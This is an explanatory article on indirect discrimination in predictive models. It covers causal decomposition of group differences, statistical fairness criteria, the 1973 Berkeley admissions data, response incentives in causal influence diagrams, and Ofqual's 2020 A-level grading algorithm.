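# Indirect discrimination through mediating variables in predictive models

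## Mediators, confounders and the three sources of a group difference

A predictive model discriminates indirectly when it treats groups unequally through characteristics other than group membership. Such a model is a formula or program that uses the records of earlier people to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether that person will repay a loan. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help decide whom to fund, interview, release or treat. Many of these models do not use a person's race or sex as an input, but they do use the person's school, degree or arrest record, which race or sex has often helped to shape.

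Research on indirect discrimination in predictive models combines statistics, computer science and anti-discrimination law. The protected attribute (A) is a trait, such as race or sex, that should not be a basis for treating people differently. The outcome (Y), also called the label, is the recorded quantity that a developer trains a model to predict, and the prediction (Ŷ) is the model's output. A mediator (W) is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that influences the outcome or the prediction. A confounder (Z) also influences the outcome and is associated with the protected attribute, but the attribute does not cause it.

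### What happens when a developer leaves the attribute out

A hypothetical lender has two equally large groups of past borrowers, group 0 and group 1. In group 0, 70% of borrowers have three months' savings and 60% are over forty. In group 1, the figures are 50% and 40%. A borrower's chance of repaying on time is 0.2, plus 0.05 for members of group 0, plus 0.3 for having three months' savings, plus 0.1 for being over forty. The repayment rate is therefore 52% in group 0 and 39% in group 1.

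The lender now trains a model on savings and age alone. Leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs is called unawareness. If the model is as accurate as those two inputs allow, its average score is 0.497 for group 0 and 0.413 for group 1. The gap has shrunk from 13 percentage points to 8.4, about two thirds of its original size. Most of the remaining gap exists because the groups differ in savings and age, which the model still uses. The other 0.4 points arise because borrowers with savings, and borrowers over forty, belong more often to group 0, so the fitted model adds to their scores part of the 0.05 that was actually associated with group membership.

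Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call unawareness ineffective because other features contain "redundant encodings" of the protected attribute, from which a model can in effect reconstruct it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also judges unawareness generally insufficient and gives geographic location as a typical example of such a feature. Neither observation settles whether the remaining 8.4 points are unfair. Savings may be a sound reason to lend, and whether to accept a difference that passes through savings is a separate question from how large it is.

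### Causal diagrams

To divide a group difference by origin, an analyst needs a description of how the variables affect one another, such as a structural causal model. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, in which the model has four parts: the observed variables, a set of background variables that represent everything outside the model, a function for each observed variable that determines its value from other variables and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

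In the lender example, each borrower's background can be a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that stands for luck, health and whatever else affects repayment. The borrower repays if U is smaller than the probability given above. We can then work out exactly what would have happened if A had been different by keeping the borrower's U, changing A, and recomputing everything that depends on A.

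Analysts rarely know the functions. They can often defend a weaker statement, namely which variables enter which function, and a causal diagram records just that, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The lender's diagram has seven connections:

```
A <- - -> Z          associated through a shared cause
A ------> W          group influences savings
A ------> Y          group influences repayment directly
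W ------> Y
Z ------> Y
W ------> Ŷ          the model uses savings
Z ------> Ŷ          the model uses age
```

The two-headed arrow stands for an unmeasured common cause. For example, a history of migration may have left group 1 younger. Plečko and Bareinboim use nearly the same diagram as a template, the "standard fairness model", which also allows an arrow from Z to W. They point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow allows for one that may be zero.

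Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, treat the prediction Ŷ as a variable in its own right, with arrows into it from the model's inputs. In such a diagram, unawareness deletes only the arrow from A to Ŷ. It leaves intact the path from A through W to Ŷ and the association between A and Ŷ that runs through Z.

A rule called d-separation turns a diagram into predictions about data. A path is any sequence of connected variables, whichever way the arrows point. If a variable on the path passes influence along (A → W → Ŷ) or is a common cause of its neighbours (Y ← W → Ŷ), comparing only people with the same value of that variable closes the path. If two arrows on the path point into a variable, such as Y in A → Y ← W, the path starts closed, and comparing only people with the same value of Y opens it. When every path between two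 variables is closed, they are d-separated and the diagram implies that they are statistically independent. In the lender's diagram, fixing W and Z closes every path from A to Ŷ, so two borrowers with the same savings and the same age bracket get the same score whatever their group, which is all that unawareness guarantees.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it, which means erasing all arrows into that variable in the causal graph. Setting a variable to a value is different from observing that value. For example, 52% of borrowers in group 0 repay, but if an intervention put everybody in group 0, 51% would repay, because 50% of all borrowers are over forty, compared with 60% of those in group 0.

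Nobody can set a person's race, and some researchers doubt that the idea of doing so makes sense. Kilbertus and colleagues call such interventions notoriously difficult to conceptualize and suggest intervening instead on a proxy, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home. A proxy is a variable that carries information about the protected attribute and that people consider an improper basis for a decision. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the effect of intervening on race has a definite meaning once the causal model is given, even if nobody intends to carry out the intervention. This answers the worry about meaning but leaves open whether one variable with a few arrows in a causal diagram adequately represents race.

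### Total variation and its three parts

The plain difference between two groups in the average value of an outcome or prediction is the total variation:

TV = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

Defining the parts of a group difference requires notation for hypothetical outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome a person would have if A were set to 0, and W(0) is the value the mediator would then take for that person. Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome if A were set to 1 but the mediator were held at W(0). No one ever observes this combination, but a causal model determines it.

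The natural direct effect is the part that the arrow from A straight to Y carries:

NDE = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)

In their lecture slides *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Bareinboim and Plecko illustrate each effect with a thought experiment about salaries. For the direct effect, they ask how a man's salary would change if he had been a woman but had the same education and employment status. In the lending example, the equivalent question is how repayment would change if a group 0 borrower belonged to group 1 but kept the same savings.

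The natural indirect effect is the part that mediators carry:

NIE = P(Y(0, W(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)

Here the borrower stays in group 0 along the direct arrow but has the savings they would have had in group 1.

The spurious effect comes from confounders and not from any effect of the protected attribute:

SE = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)

The formula measures how people actually in group 1 would differ from people actually in group 0 if everyone had been in group 0. Any such difference must come from something other than A. The formula appears in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which follows a 2018 proposal by Zhang and Bareinboim. Definitions of the indirect effect differ in direction. Plečko and Bareinboim define it from group 1 to group 0 and subtract it, whereas the form above is the one in *Survey on Causal-based Machine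 Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020).

All these differences measure the change from group 0 to group 1, so they are negative for the lender. The total variation is 0.39 − 0.52 = −0.13. With everyone set to group 0, the repayment rate is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.51. Removing the direct advantage but leaving savings unchanged gives 0.46, a direct effect of −0.05. Keeping the advantage but lowering the share with savings from 0.7 to 0.5 gives 0.45, an indirect effect of −0.06. The spurious effect is the difference that remains when both groups have the direct advantage and the savings of group 0 but keep their own ages. Group 1 then repays at a rate of 0.50 and group 0 at 0.52, a difference of −0.02.

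The same calculation works for the prediction, with Ŷ in place of Y. The table gives the sizes of the parts, all of which favour group 0.

| Part of the gap | Recorded repayment (Y) | Score of the model without A (Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.050 | 0 |
| Indirect, through savings | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| Spurious, through age | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Total | 0.130 | 0.084 |

Removing the protected attribute from the model's inputs eliminated its direct effect on the score, but made the parts of the group difference due to mediators and confounders slightly larger than they were in the records.

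### When the parts do not simply add up

The lender's three parts sum to the total because group, savings and age each add a fixed amount to the chance of repayment, whatever the values of the others. Suppose instead the extra 0.05 goes only to members of group 0 who have savings. The repayment rates are 0.505 for group 0 and 0.39 for group 1, a total difference of −0.115. The direct effect is −0.035, the indirect effect −0.07 and the spurious effect −0.02, which sum to −0.125. The 0.01 discrepancy comes from an interaction between group and savings, since the direct advantage averages 0.035 when 70% of people have savings but only 0.025 when 50% do.

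*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) describes the extra terms. One compares the direct effect at the two levels of the mediator, as in the calculation above. Another compares the attribute's total effect in group 1 with its total effect in group 0, to capture interaction between causal and spurious routes. Plečko proposes a statistical test for each term, so an analyst can use the simpler sum when the data show no sign of interaction. A general formula covers the remaining cases, under assumptions about unmeasured causes.

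Interactions can also hide an effect completely. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that hires young women 20 percentage points less often than young men with the same qualifications, and older men 20 points less often than older women. Half the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect averaged over all applicants is zero, even though sex is a factor in every decision.

A total can also mislead when its parts have opposite signs. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses US health survey data in which the direct effect of belonging to a racial minority on the risk of diabetes is +5.7 percentage points. The spurious effect is −5.2 points, because the minority group is younger and younger people have less diabetes. These two effects sum to only +0.5 points, which hides the size of each.

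Makhlouf and colleagues give an example in which the cancellation is complete. A school system decides which teachers to fire and is suspected of penalizing those whose pupils started the year at a low level. The firing rate is 5.8% both for teachers of low-level classes and for the rest. But the neighbourhood of the school affects both the pupils' level and the firing decision. If every teacher had a low-level class, the rate would be 13%, and if every teacher had a high-level class, it would be 4.4%. The observed rates don't show this difference because the teachers most likely to be fired, at 25%, are those with low-level classes in rich neighbourhoods, and there are few of them. A total variation of zero is therefore not evidence that the protected attribute has no effect.

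### Two ways in which an outcome is unequally produced

The analysis so far takes the recorded outcome as given. But how the records were produced also matters, because a gap in Y can have either of two origins, which call for different responses.

The real outcome may differ between groups because their members lived under different conditions. Group 1 has fewer savings, and people without savings miss more payments. If a model predicts more missed payments for group 1, its prediction is then correct. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), a working paper on mortgage denials, describes how generations of discriminatory housing and lending practices in the United States have worsened the debt ratios of Black applicants, which lenders then treat as an ordinary measure of risk. Such unequal conditions, which shape mediators or outcomes before anyone trains a model, are called upstream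 inequality. Rajamanickam argues that this part of a gap should also be remedied upstream, through changes to wealth, underwriting guidelines or community investment, while a direct effect calls for changing the model.

A group difference can also arise because the record misstates what happened. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will make more arrests there even if offending is equal, and a model trained on arrests will rate its residents as more dangerous than they are. Accuracy in predicting arrests does not justify these ratings, because the model is being used to judge who is likely to offend.

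A causal diagram of the recorded variables does not distinguish these two cases. The lender's direct effect of 0.05 could have arisen because loan officers gave group 0 lower interest rates, so more of its members actually repaid on time. Or the officers could have waived late marks for group 0, whose members paid no more punctually than anyone else. The diagram has the same arrow from A to Y, with the same effect of 0.05, in both cases. Telling them apart requires finding out how the officers worked, or finding a second measurement of repayment that they did not handle.

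### Three statistical criteria

Much of the literature on fair prediction compares rates between groups without using causal diagrams. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) defines the three best-known criteria roughly as follows.

- Demographic parity: the prediction is independent of the protected attribute, so that both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate.
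- Equalized odds: among people with the same outcome, the prediction is independent of the protected attribute.
- Predictive parity: among people with the same prediction, the outcome is independent of the protected attribute.

Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score exceeds 0.5. With the model described above, those are exactly the people with savings. The rule fails all three criteria when applied to the past borrowers.

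| Rate | Group 0 | Group 1 | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.70 | 0.50 | Demographic parity |
| Approved, among those who repaid | 0.82 | 0.69 | Equalized odds |
| Approved, among those who did not repay | 0.57 | 0.38 | Equalized odds |
| Repaid, among those approved | 0.61 | 0.54 | Predictive parity |
| Repaid, among those refused | 0.31 | 0.24 | Predictive parity |

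Tang and colleagues report that no two of the three criteria can hold together except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal outcome rates, so no adjustment would have satisfied all three. Each criterion also has a weakness. Demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' outcome rates differ. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, which Hardt and colleagues count as its chief merit, but it also permits a model that exactly reproduces a skewed record of outcomes.

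All three are limited because they depend only on how A, Y and Ŷ occur together, and different causal routes can produce the same joint pattern. If, in the lender's example, group membership does not influence savings and some unmeasured factor, such as region of birth, instead influences group, savings and age, the arrow from A to W disappears and savings become a confounder. The 0.06 that was an indirect effect is now spurious. Yet every number in the table, and every other statistic the lender could compute from its files, can stay the same.

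Hardt and colleagues prove that their own criterion cannot distinguish between two scenarios that many people would judge differently. In the first, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature that simply stands for the group, such as the language spoken at home. Many people would call this profiling. In the second, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and is the only thing that determines repayment. Many people would see nothing directly discriminatory in this score. Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any test that uses only those three variables must therefore give both scores the same result.

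Kilbertus and colleagues extend the argument to tests that also use the model's input features. They call a variable "resolving" if the attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Some would say this of savings. Their theorem states that no criterion based on observed data alone can determine, in general, whether the attribute influences the most accurate prediction along a path that avoids all resolving variables. They acknowledge that the theorem is limited, because their two example diagrams yield the same data only when certain influences are balanced in a way that mimics independence. An analyst who assumes that no such coincidences occur can use data to rule out some diagrams. They answer that these coincidences arise naturally in designed predictors, since a developer may deliberately tune a model so that influences cancel. Even without coincidences,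 the lender could not tell from its files whether group membership shapes savings or merely accompanies them. It would need to know how people in the two groups came to have savings.

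## Berkeley admissions in 1973 and the choice of department

The best-known real case of a mediator behind a group difference is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Faculty committees made the decisions without a predictive model, but the causal question is the same as for the lender. The protected attribute is the applicant's sex, the mediator is the department the applicant chose, and the outcome is admission.

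Berkeley decided on 12,763 complete applications for autumn 1973. It admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, about 277 more women would have got in. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell tried to find who was responsible. All three worked at Berkeley, where Hammel was an associate dean of the Graduate Division. Many retellings add that the university was facing a lawsuit over these figures, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (The Refsmmat Report, 2016) calls this story an urban legend.

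### The search for the missing women

Each department's faculty largely decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues tested the departments one at a time. Of the 101 departments, 85 had women applicants and rejected at least one applicant. Four of these admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. These results could not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

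Men and women had applied to different departments, which explained the gap in admission rates. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and departments that attracted many women tended to admit a smaller share of applicants of either sex. Bickel and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate and added up the results. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women, 60 fewer than Berkeley had actually admitted. Statisticians call such a reversal between combined and departmental figures Simpson's paradox.

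Opposite biases in different departments can cancel out in a sum, so they also examined each department's record over five years. Of 94 units, two had admitted notably fewer women than expected (56 fewer in all) and two notably fewer men (50 fewer in all). They thought one of the shortfalls of women probably came from a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men.

The reversal is easiest to see in the six largest departments. The University of Pennsylvania's teaching page *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, which draws on a statistics textbook, gives their figures.

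| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, yet their overall admission rate was about 14 percentage points lower. More than half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to department A or B, which admitted most of their applicants.

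The size of women's advantage within departments depends on how the departments are weighted. Weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives admission rates of 43% for women and 39% for men, according to the Pennsylvania page. Weighting by the number of male applicants puts women about 7 points ahead. The difference is almost zero when departments are weighted by the number of female applicants, because women's advantage was concentrated in department A, where few women applied.

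### Which effect counted as fair

Bickel and colleagues did not use causal diagrams, but later writers have usually drawn the case like this:

```
Sex ---------> Department
Department --> Admission
Sex ---------> Admission      the direct effect
```

The Berkeley analysis looked for discrimination in the direct effect of sex on admission. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount a thought experiment by Judea Pearl that isolates this effect, in which every woman keeps her choice of department but writes "male" on the application form. In the six departments above, about 30% of the women would still get in. If instead the men applied to departments in the same proportions as the women, their admission rate would fall from 45% to 30%. On this reading, almost the whole gap is an indirect effect through department.

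Bickel and colleagues found no general pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees and attributed that indirect effect to "prior screening at earlier levels of the educational system". They did not call the effect just, and wrote that upbringing and schooling direct women towards fields that are more crowded, less well funded and often worse for finding professional work.

### When comparing within departments misleads

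Comparing men and women within a department shows the direct effect only if nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal made this objection in an exchange with Bickel published in *Statistics and Public Policy*, a 1977 volume by Fairley and Mosteller. According to Bhadane and colleagues, Kruskal gave an example in which a hidden factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, makes the Berkeley analysis go wrong.

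An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A state university has two departments and receives applications from 400 men and 400 women. Half of the men and half of the women live in the state. Both departments admit 70% of resident men, 60% of resident women, 20% of non-resident men and 10% of non-resident women. A woman's chance of admission is therefore 10 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same residence status.

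| Applicants | Residents admitted | Others admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, men | 126 of 180 | 24 of 120 | 50% |
| Department 1, women | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50% |
| Department 2, men | 14 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 30% |
| Department 2, women | 72 of 120 | 18 of 180 | 30% |

An investigator without residence records sees men and women admitted at equal rates in each department and finds no discrimination. The overall rates, 45% for men and 35% for women, measure the penalty correctly, and dividing the data by department hides it.

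This happens because men and residents both favour department 1. A woman who applies there is therefore more likely to be a resident than a man who does (80% against 60%), and the same holds in department 2 (40% against 20%). In the diagram, the arrows from sex and residence both point to department, so comparing people within a department opens the path sex → department ← residence → admission. Here the advantage women gain along this path exactly offsets the penalty. With other numbers, the same mechanism could make a fair committee look biased.

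Bickel and colleagues stated the related assumption that male and female applicants within any discipline do not differ in qualifications or other legitimate grounds for admission. The example shows that the two groups can differ in these respects within every department even when they do not differ overall.

Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the six large departments while allowing for a hidden cause of this kind. If sex has no direct effect on admission, two shares must sum to no more than 1 in every department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and were admitted, or the same share of all female applicants, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the two shares who applied there and were rejected. The Berkeley data satisfy this inequality, so Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the data leave the fairness of the decisions "undecidable".

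The largest sum, in department C, is about 0.32, well below the limit of 1, so the data pass the test. But the test could not have found discrimination in these data. Only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied to department C, so its sum would have been 0.44 even if the department had admitted every man and no woman. The sums for the other five departments could not have exceeded 1 either. The reanalysis therefore shows how much the 1975 conclusion relies on the absence of a hidden common cause, but it gives no evidence that such a cause existed.

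### Department as a resolving variable or a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues offer two definitions for recording, in a causal diagram, whether people accept an indirect effect.

- A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some directed path leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable, one whose dependence on the attribute people accept.
- A decision shows *potential proxy discrimination* if some directed path from the protected attribute reaches it through a proxy, a variable judged an improper ground for the decision. It shows actual *proxy discrimination* if setting the proxy to a different value by intervention would change the probabilities of the possible decisions.

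If department choice is a resolving variable, the path through it is acceptable, and only a direct arrow from sex to admission would be unresolved discrimination. Otherwise, the path through department choice is itself unresolved discrimination, and an admissions committee would contribute to it even without knowing applicants' sex.

Calling department a proxy has a more drastic consequence, because moving an applicant from one department to another must then leave the chance of admission unchanged. Department A admitted 64% of its applicants and department F 6%, so Berkeley fails this test unless hidden differences between their applicants explain the gap. To pass, it would have had to make all departments equally easy to enter.

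The two definitions also treat unclassified variables differently. An analyst looking for unresolved discrimination objects to every path that nobody has justified, while one looking for proxy discrimination objects only to paths that someone has identified as problematic. An unclassified department choice would therefore count against Berkeley only under the definition of unresolved discrimination.

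### Whether department is a legitimate ground

The argument for treating department as an acceptable mediator is that applicants choose it themselves and that a committee can only fill the places it has. A history committee cannot admit someone to engineering, and it is not responsible for how many applications it receives.

The case against begins with how applicants choose a department. Bickel and colleagues point out that many graduate fields require mathematics, which women had less often studied. Across 83 programmes, those that required or recommended more undergraduate mathematics tended to admit a larger share of their applicants, with a correlation of 0.38. One explanation they suggest is that people who lacked the mathematics crowded into other fields. A choice made after years of unequal preparation is weak evidence of what an applicant would otherwise have wanted. A department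 may also have influenced the choice itself by putting women off through its reputation or its treatment of earlier students.

A department's admission rate depends on how many places it has as well as how many people apply, and the university influences the number of places through funding. Bickel and colleagues add that students in the humanities and social sciences took longer to finish, which left less room for new ones each year. If each of the six large departments had admitted men and women at the same 39% rate, the average for all six, there would have been no gap, even with men and women applying exactly as they did. The indirect effect therefore requires both a difference in where men and women apply and a difference in how hard departments are to enter, and the university has some control over the second.

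The answer therefore depends on whose conduct is in question. Department can reasonably count as a resolving variable in a complaint against a single admissions committee, which controls neither schooling nor budgets, but this is much harder to defend in a complaint against the university, which allocates the places.

### Two universities with the same causal path

Everyone in this dispute so far has assumed that the university uses department choice for an ordinary administrative purpose. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that Pearl's defence of Berkeley depends on this assumption, and compare two imaginary universities to show why it matters. Both want students who will perform well, and both consider the applicant's department without looking at sex. The first considers department in order to fit the right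 number of students into each one. The second wants fewer women, and covertly lowers the admission rate in departments that women tend to choose.

The causal path is sex → department → admission at both universities. The two could have the same admission rates if the departments that women prefer have few places. Someone who had to label the path would call it fair at the first university and unfair at the second, but nothing in the path itself supports the distinction.

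Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two universities by what each would gain from knowing an applicant's sex. They add the decision-maker's objective to the causal diagram and say that a decision-maker has an *observation incentive* for a variable if seeing it before deciding would help the decision-maker achieve that objective better, on average. Once the first university knows the department, learning the applicant's sex would not help it fill its places. The second university could use that information, and it uses department as a substitute. At Berkeley, department would have been an informative substitute for sex, given the contrast between English and mechanical engineering. Everitt and colleagues say only that the second university *may* have the incentive, because a diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are.

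They acknowledge that an outsider may be unable to discover a university's objectives, but they see an advantage for machine learning, where developers know what objective they are training a system to optimize. That advantage is smaller when the system learns from past decisions. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the second university's admissions from the applicant's department. The model's objective is accuracy, and knowing an applicant's sex would not improve its predictions because those past decisions depended only on department. By the definition above there is no observation incentive for sex, yet the model would reproduce the low admission rates that the university set to keep women out. To detect this, an investigator would have to examine how the university arrived at those rates.

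## Predicting university grades from a student's school

A model's training objective can reward predictions that are influenced by a protected attribute. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows how to detect this from a causal diagram. In its example, a hypothetical university predicts applicants' future grades to decide whom to admit. The university wants the predictions to be accurate without treating applicants differently by race or gender.

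### A predictor with two inputs

The predictor uses each applicant's gender and high school, but not race. Everitt and colleagues assume that race influences which high school a student attends, that the school influences the quality of the student's education, and that education influences the university grade. They assume that gender influences none of these. Their causal influence diagram shows these assumptions, along with the decision (the predicted grade) and its objective (accuracy).

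```
Race -------------> High school
High school ------> Education
Education --------> Grade
High school ------> Predicted grade     input
Gender -----------> Predicted grade     input
Grade ------------> Accuracy
Predicted grade --> Accuracy
```

A predictor is optimal if no other rule with the same inputs is more accurate on average. A predictor *responds* to a variable if changing that variable would change the prediction for at least one possible applicant. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal predictor responds to it. "Incentive" here describes the objective and does not imply a motive. If race has a response incentive, a developer cannot reach the highest possible accuracy with these inputs unless race influences the predictions.

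### Reading the incentive from the diagram

The criterion has three steps.

1. Find the *requisite observations*. An input is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from the objective once the prediction and all the other inputs are fixed. Otherwise it is requisite.
2. Delete the arrow from every nonrequisite input to the prediction. The result is the *minimal reduction* of the diagram.
3. Look for a directed path from the attribute to the prediction in the minimal reduction. The diagram allows a response incentive on the attribute if and only if such a path exists.

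Two paths connect gender to accuracy. The first goes through the predicted grade, and fixing the predicted grade closes it. The second goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and then through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Fixing the predicted grade opens this path because the arrows from gender and high school meet there, but fixing high school closes it again. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, and step 2 removes its arrow to the predicted grade. High school is requisite because its path through education and the actual grade stays open. The minimal reduction still contains race → high school → predicted grade, so a response incentive is possible for race but not for gender.

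Everitt and colleagues prove the criterion in both directions. If no path remains, some optimal predictor ignores all the nonrequisite inputs, and the attribute cannot influence it. If a path does remain, they construct a model with the same arrows in which every optimal predictor responds to the attribute. In the grade example, the construction makes high school a coin flip between −1 and 1, multiplied by a race variable that normally equals 1. The grade equals the school value, so the best prediction does too. Setting the race variable to 0 would make the school value 0 for everyone, so at least some predictions would change.

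As with observation incentives, the diagram shows only what is possible. It could look the same if all high schools taught equally well, but then information about the school would not improve the predictions.

### How race can matter without adding information

Suppose there are two schools, North and South, and two equally large groups of students. Students from North average 70 at university and students from South average 60, whichever group they belong to. In group 0, 80% of students attend North, compared with 40% in group 1.

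The developer measures accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades. The predictor with the lowest error predicts a grade of 70 for everyone from North and 60 for everyone from South. The average prediction is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 for group 0 and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64 for group 1.

Adding an applicant's race as an input would not improve this predictor, because the two groups do equally well within each school. Race therefore has no observation incentive, the property that distinguished the two imaginary universities. Everitt and colleagues call this property *value of information*. Their test is to add an arrow from race to the predicted grade and check whether race would then be requisite. Race would not be requisite here, because high school is already an input and blocks the only path from race to the actual grade.

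Race still affects the prediction because it affects which school a student attends. Suppose 40% of people would attend North whatever their group, 20% would attend South whatever their group, and the remaining 40% would attend North only if they belonged to group 0. Then two thirds of the group 1 students at South would have attended North if they had belonged to group 0, and their predicted grades would have been 10 points higher. Averaged over everyone, the effect is 4 points, which is the whole gap between 68 and 64.

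### When every optimal predictor is unfair

A prediction is counterfactually unfair if changing the person's protected attribute would have changed the prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal predictors are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive.

The proof has to allow for predictors that choose partly at random. If some optimal predictor is counterfactually fair, the set of predictions it might give an applicant is the same whatever the applicant's race. A fixed rule that always picks the lowest of those predictions is just as accurate, because an optimal predictor never chooses a prediction that is worse than another available one. This rule is therefore optimal and does not respond to race, so race has no response incentive. Conversely, if race has no response incentive, some optimal predictor gives each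 applicant the same prediction whatever their race and is therefore counterfactually fair.

With North and South, the only optimal predictor is unfair with respect to race, but a predictor can be optimal without using gender. The objective therefore does not reward unfairness with respect to gender. Such unfairness is still possible, because gender is an input and a model trained on few records might learn a chance difference between men and women.

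An incentivized influence is not necessarily objectionable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) discuss a car accident predictor that uses applicants' addresses. Race influences address, so race has a response incentive, but they note that someone might defend address as reasonable to consider, which would make it a resolving variable. That defence is weaker in their example because address affects only how many accidents are recorded, not how many happen. A high school, by contrast, changes what its pupils learn, but the response incentive criterion does not distinguish between the two cases.

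Carey and colleagues suggest combining two tests, so that an attribute raises concern only if it has both a response incentive and value of information. The grade predictor passes this combined test because race has a response incentive but no value of information. Anyone who objects to the 4-point gap will find the combined test too lenient.

### A-level grades in England in 2020

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used schools' past results to award grades. Because of COVID-19, the government had cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use for admission. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Ofqual asked schools to submit a grade for each student in each subject and to rank the students.

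Ofqual (2020), in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains why it did not simply award the teachers' grades. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and some schools had been more generous than others. Research also suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but forecast how many of each grade a school should receive:

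P = c + r(q − p)

All the terms refer to one subject at one school and to the share of students who reach a given grade or better.

- P is the forecast share for 2020.
- c is the share among the school's students in earlier years.
- p is the share that national patterns would predict for those earlier students from their exam results at 16.
- q is the same prediction for the 2020 students.
- r is the proportion of students whose results at 16 were available, either in 2020 or in the earlier years, whichever is lower.

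Ofqual illustrates the method with a class of 35. In earlier years, 42.7% of the school's students had achieved a B or better. Results at 16 predicted 38.3% for those students and 43.7% for the 2020 class, and r was 0.89. The forecast was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%, or about 17 students. The top 17 in the teachers' ranking therefore received a B or better and the 18th received a C, whatever grades the teachers had proposed. The forecast also put 3.1% of the class, about one student, below an E, so the student ranked last received a U. Finally, Ofqual had the exam boards place all students on a common scale and adjust the grade boundaries to fit a national forecast.

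A student's own results at 16 counted only as part of the class average. The method also did not account for whether a school was improving. Ofqual justified this with data on exams at 16, in which only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. Students at an improving school still received a forecast based on its weaker years.

Ofqual compared several methods on past data and chose this one largely for its accuracy. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of the test predictions were within one grade of the real result. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that the ranking of students was correct, and an applicant can lose a university place because of a one-grade error.

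Family background and ethnicity can influence which school a student attends, so a protected attribute could affect predicted grades through school here too. A student who moved to a school with better past results would have more high grades to compete for, but might also rank lower in the class. If the better results came entirely from more able students, these two effects could cancel out. An exceptional student at a school with a poor record would still be at a disadvantage. If nobody there had earned an A* and the new class had results at 16 similar to those of earlier classes, the forecast contained no A* for anyone.

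### Small classes and different types of school

A forecast based on a handful of past students is unreliable, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the earlier years, an average that lies closer to the smaller figure. If this mean was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the forecast alone determined how many of each grade the school received, and between those values Ofqual combined the two. For example, a school with 8 students in 2020 and 24 in the earlier years has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

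Because teachers' grades were generally higher, this rule favoured small classes. The forecast alone determined the distribution of grades at 71% of the schools that offered mathematics but at 2% of those that offered German. The share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 0.8 percentage points in mathematics and 13.3 points in German. Ofqual had considered offsetting the higher grades in small classes by lowering grades in larger ones, but decided that this would be unfair to the students in the larger classes.

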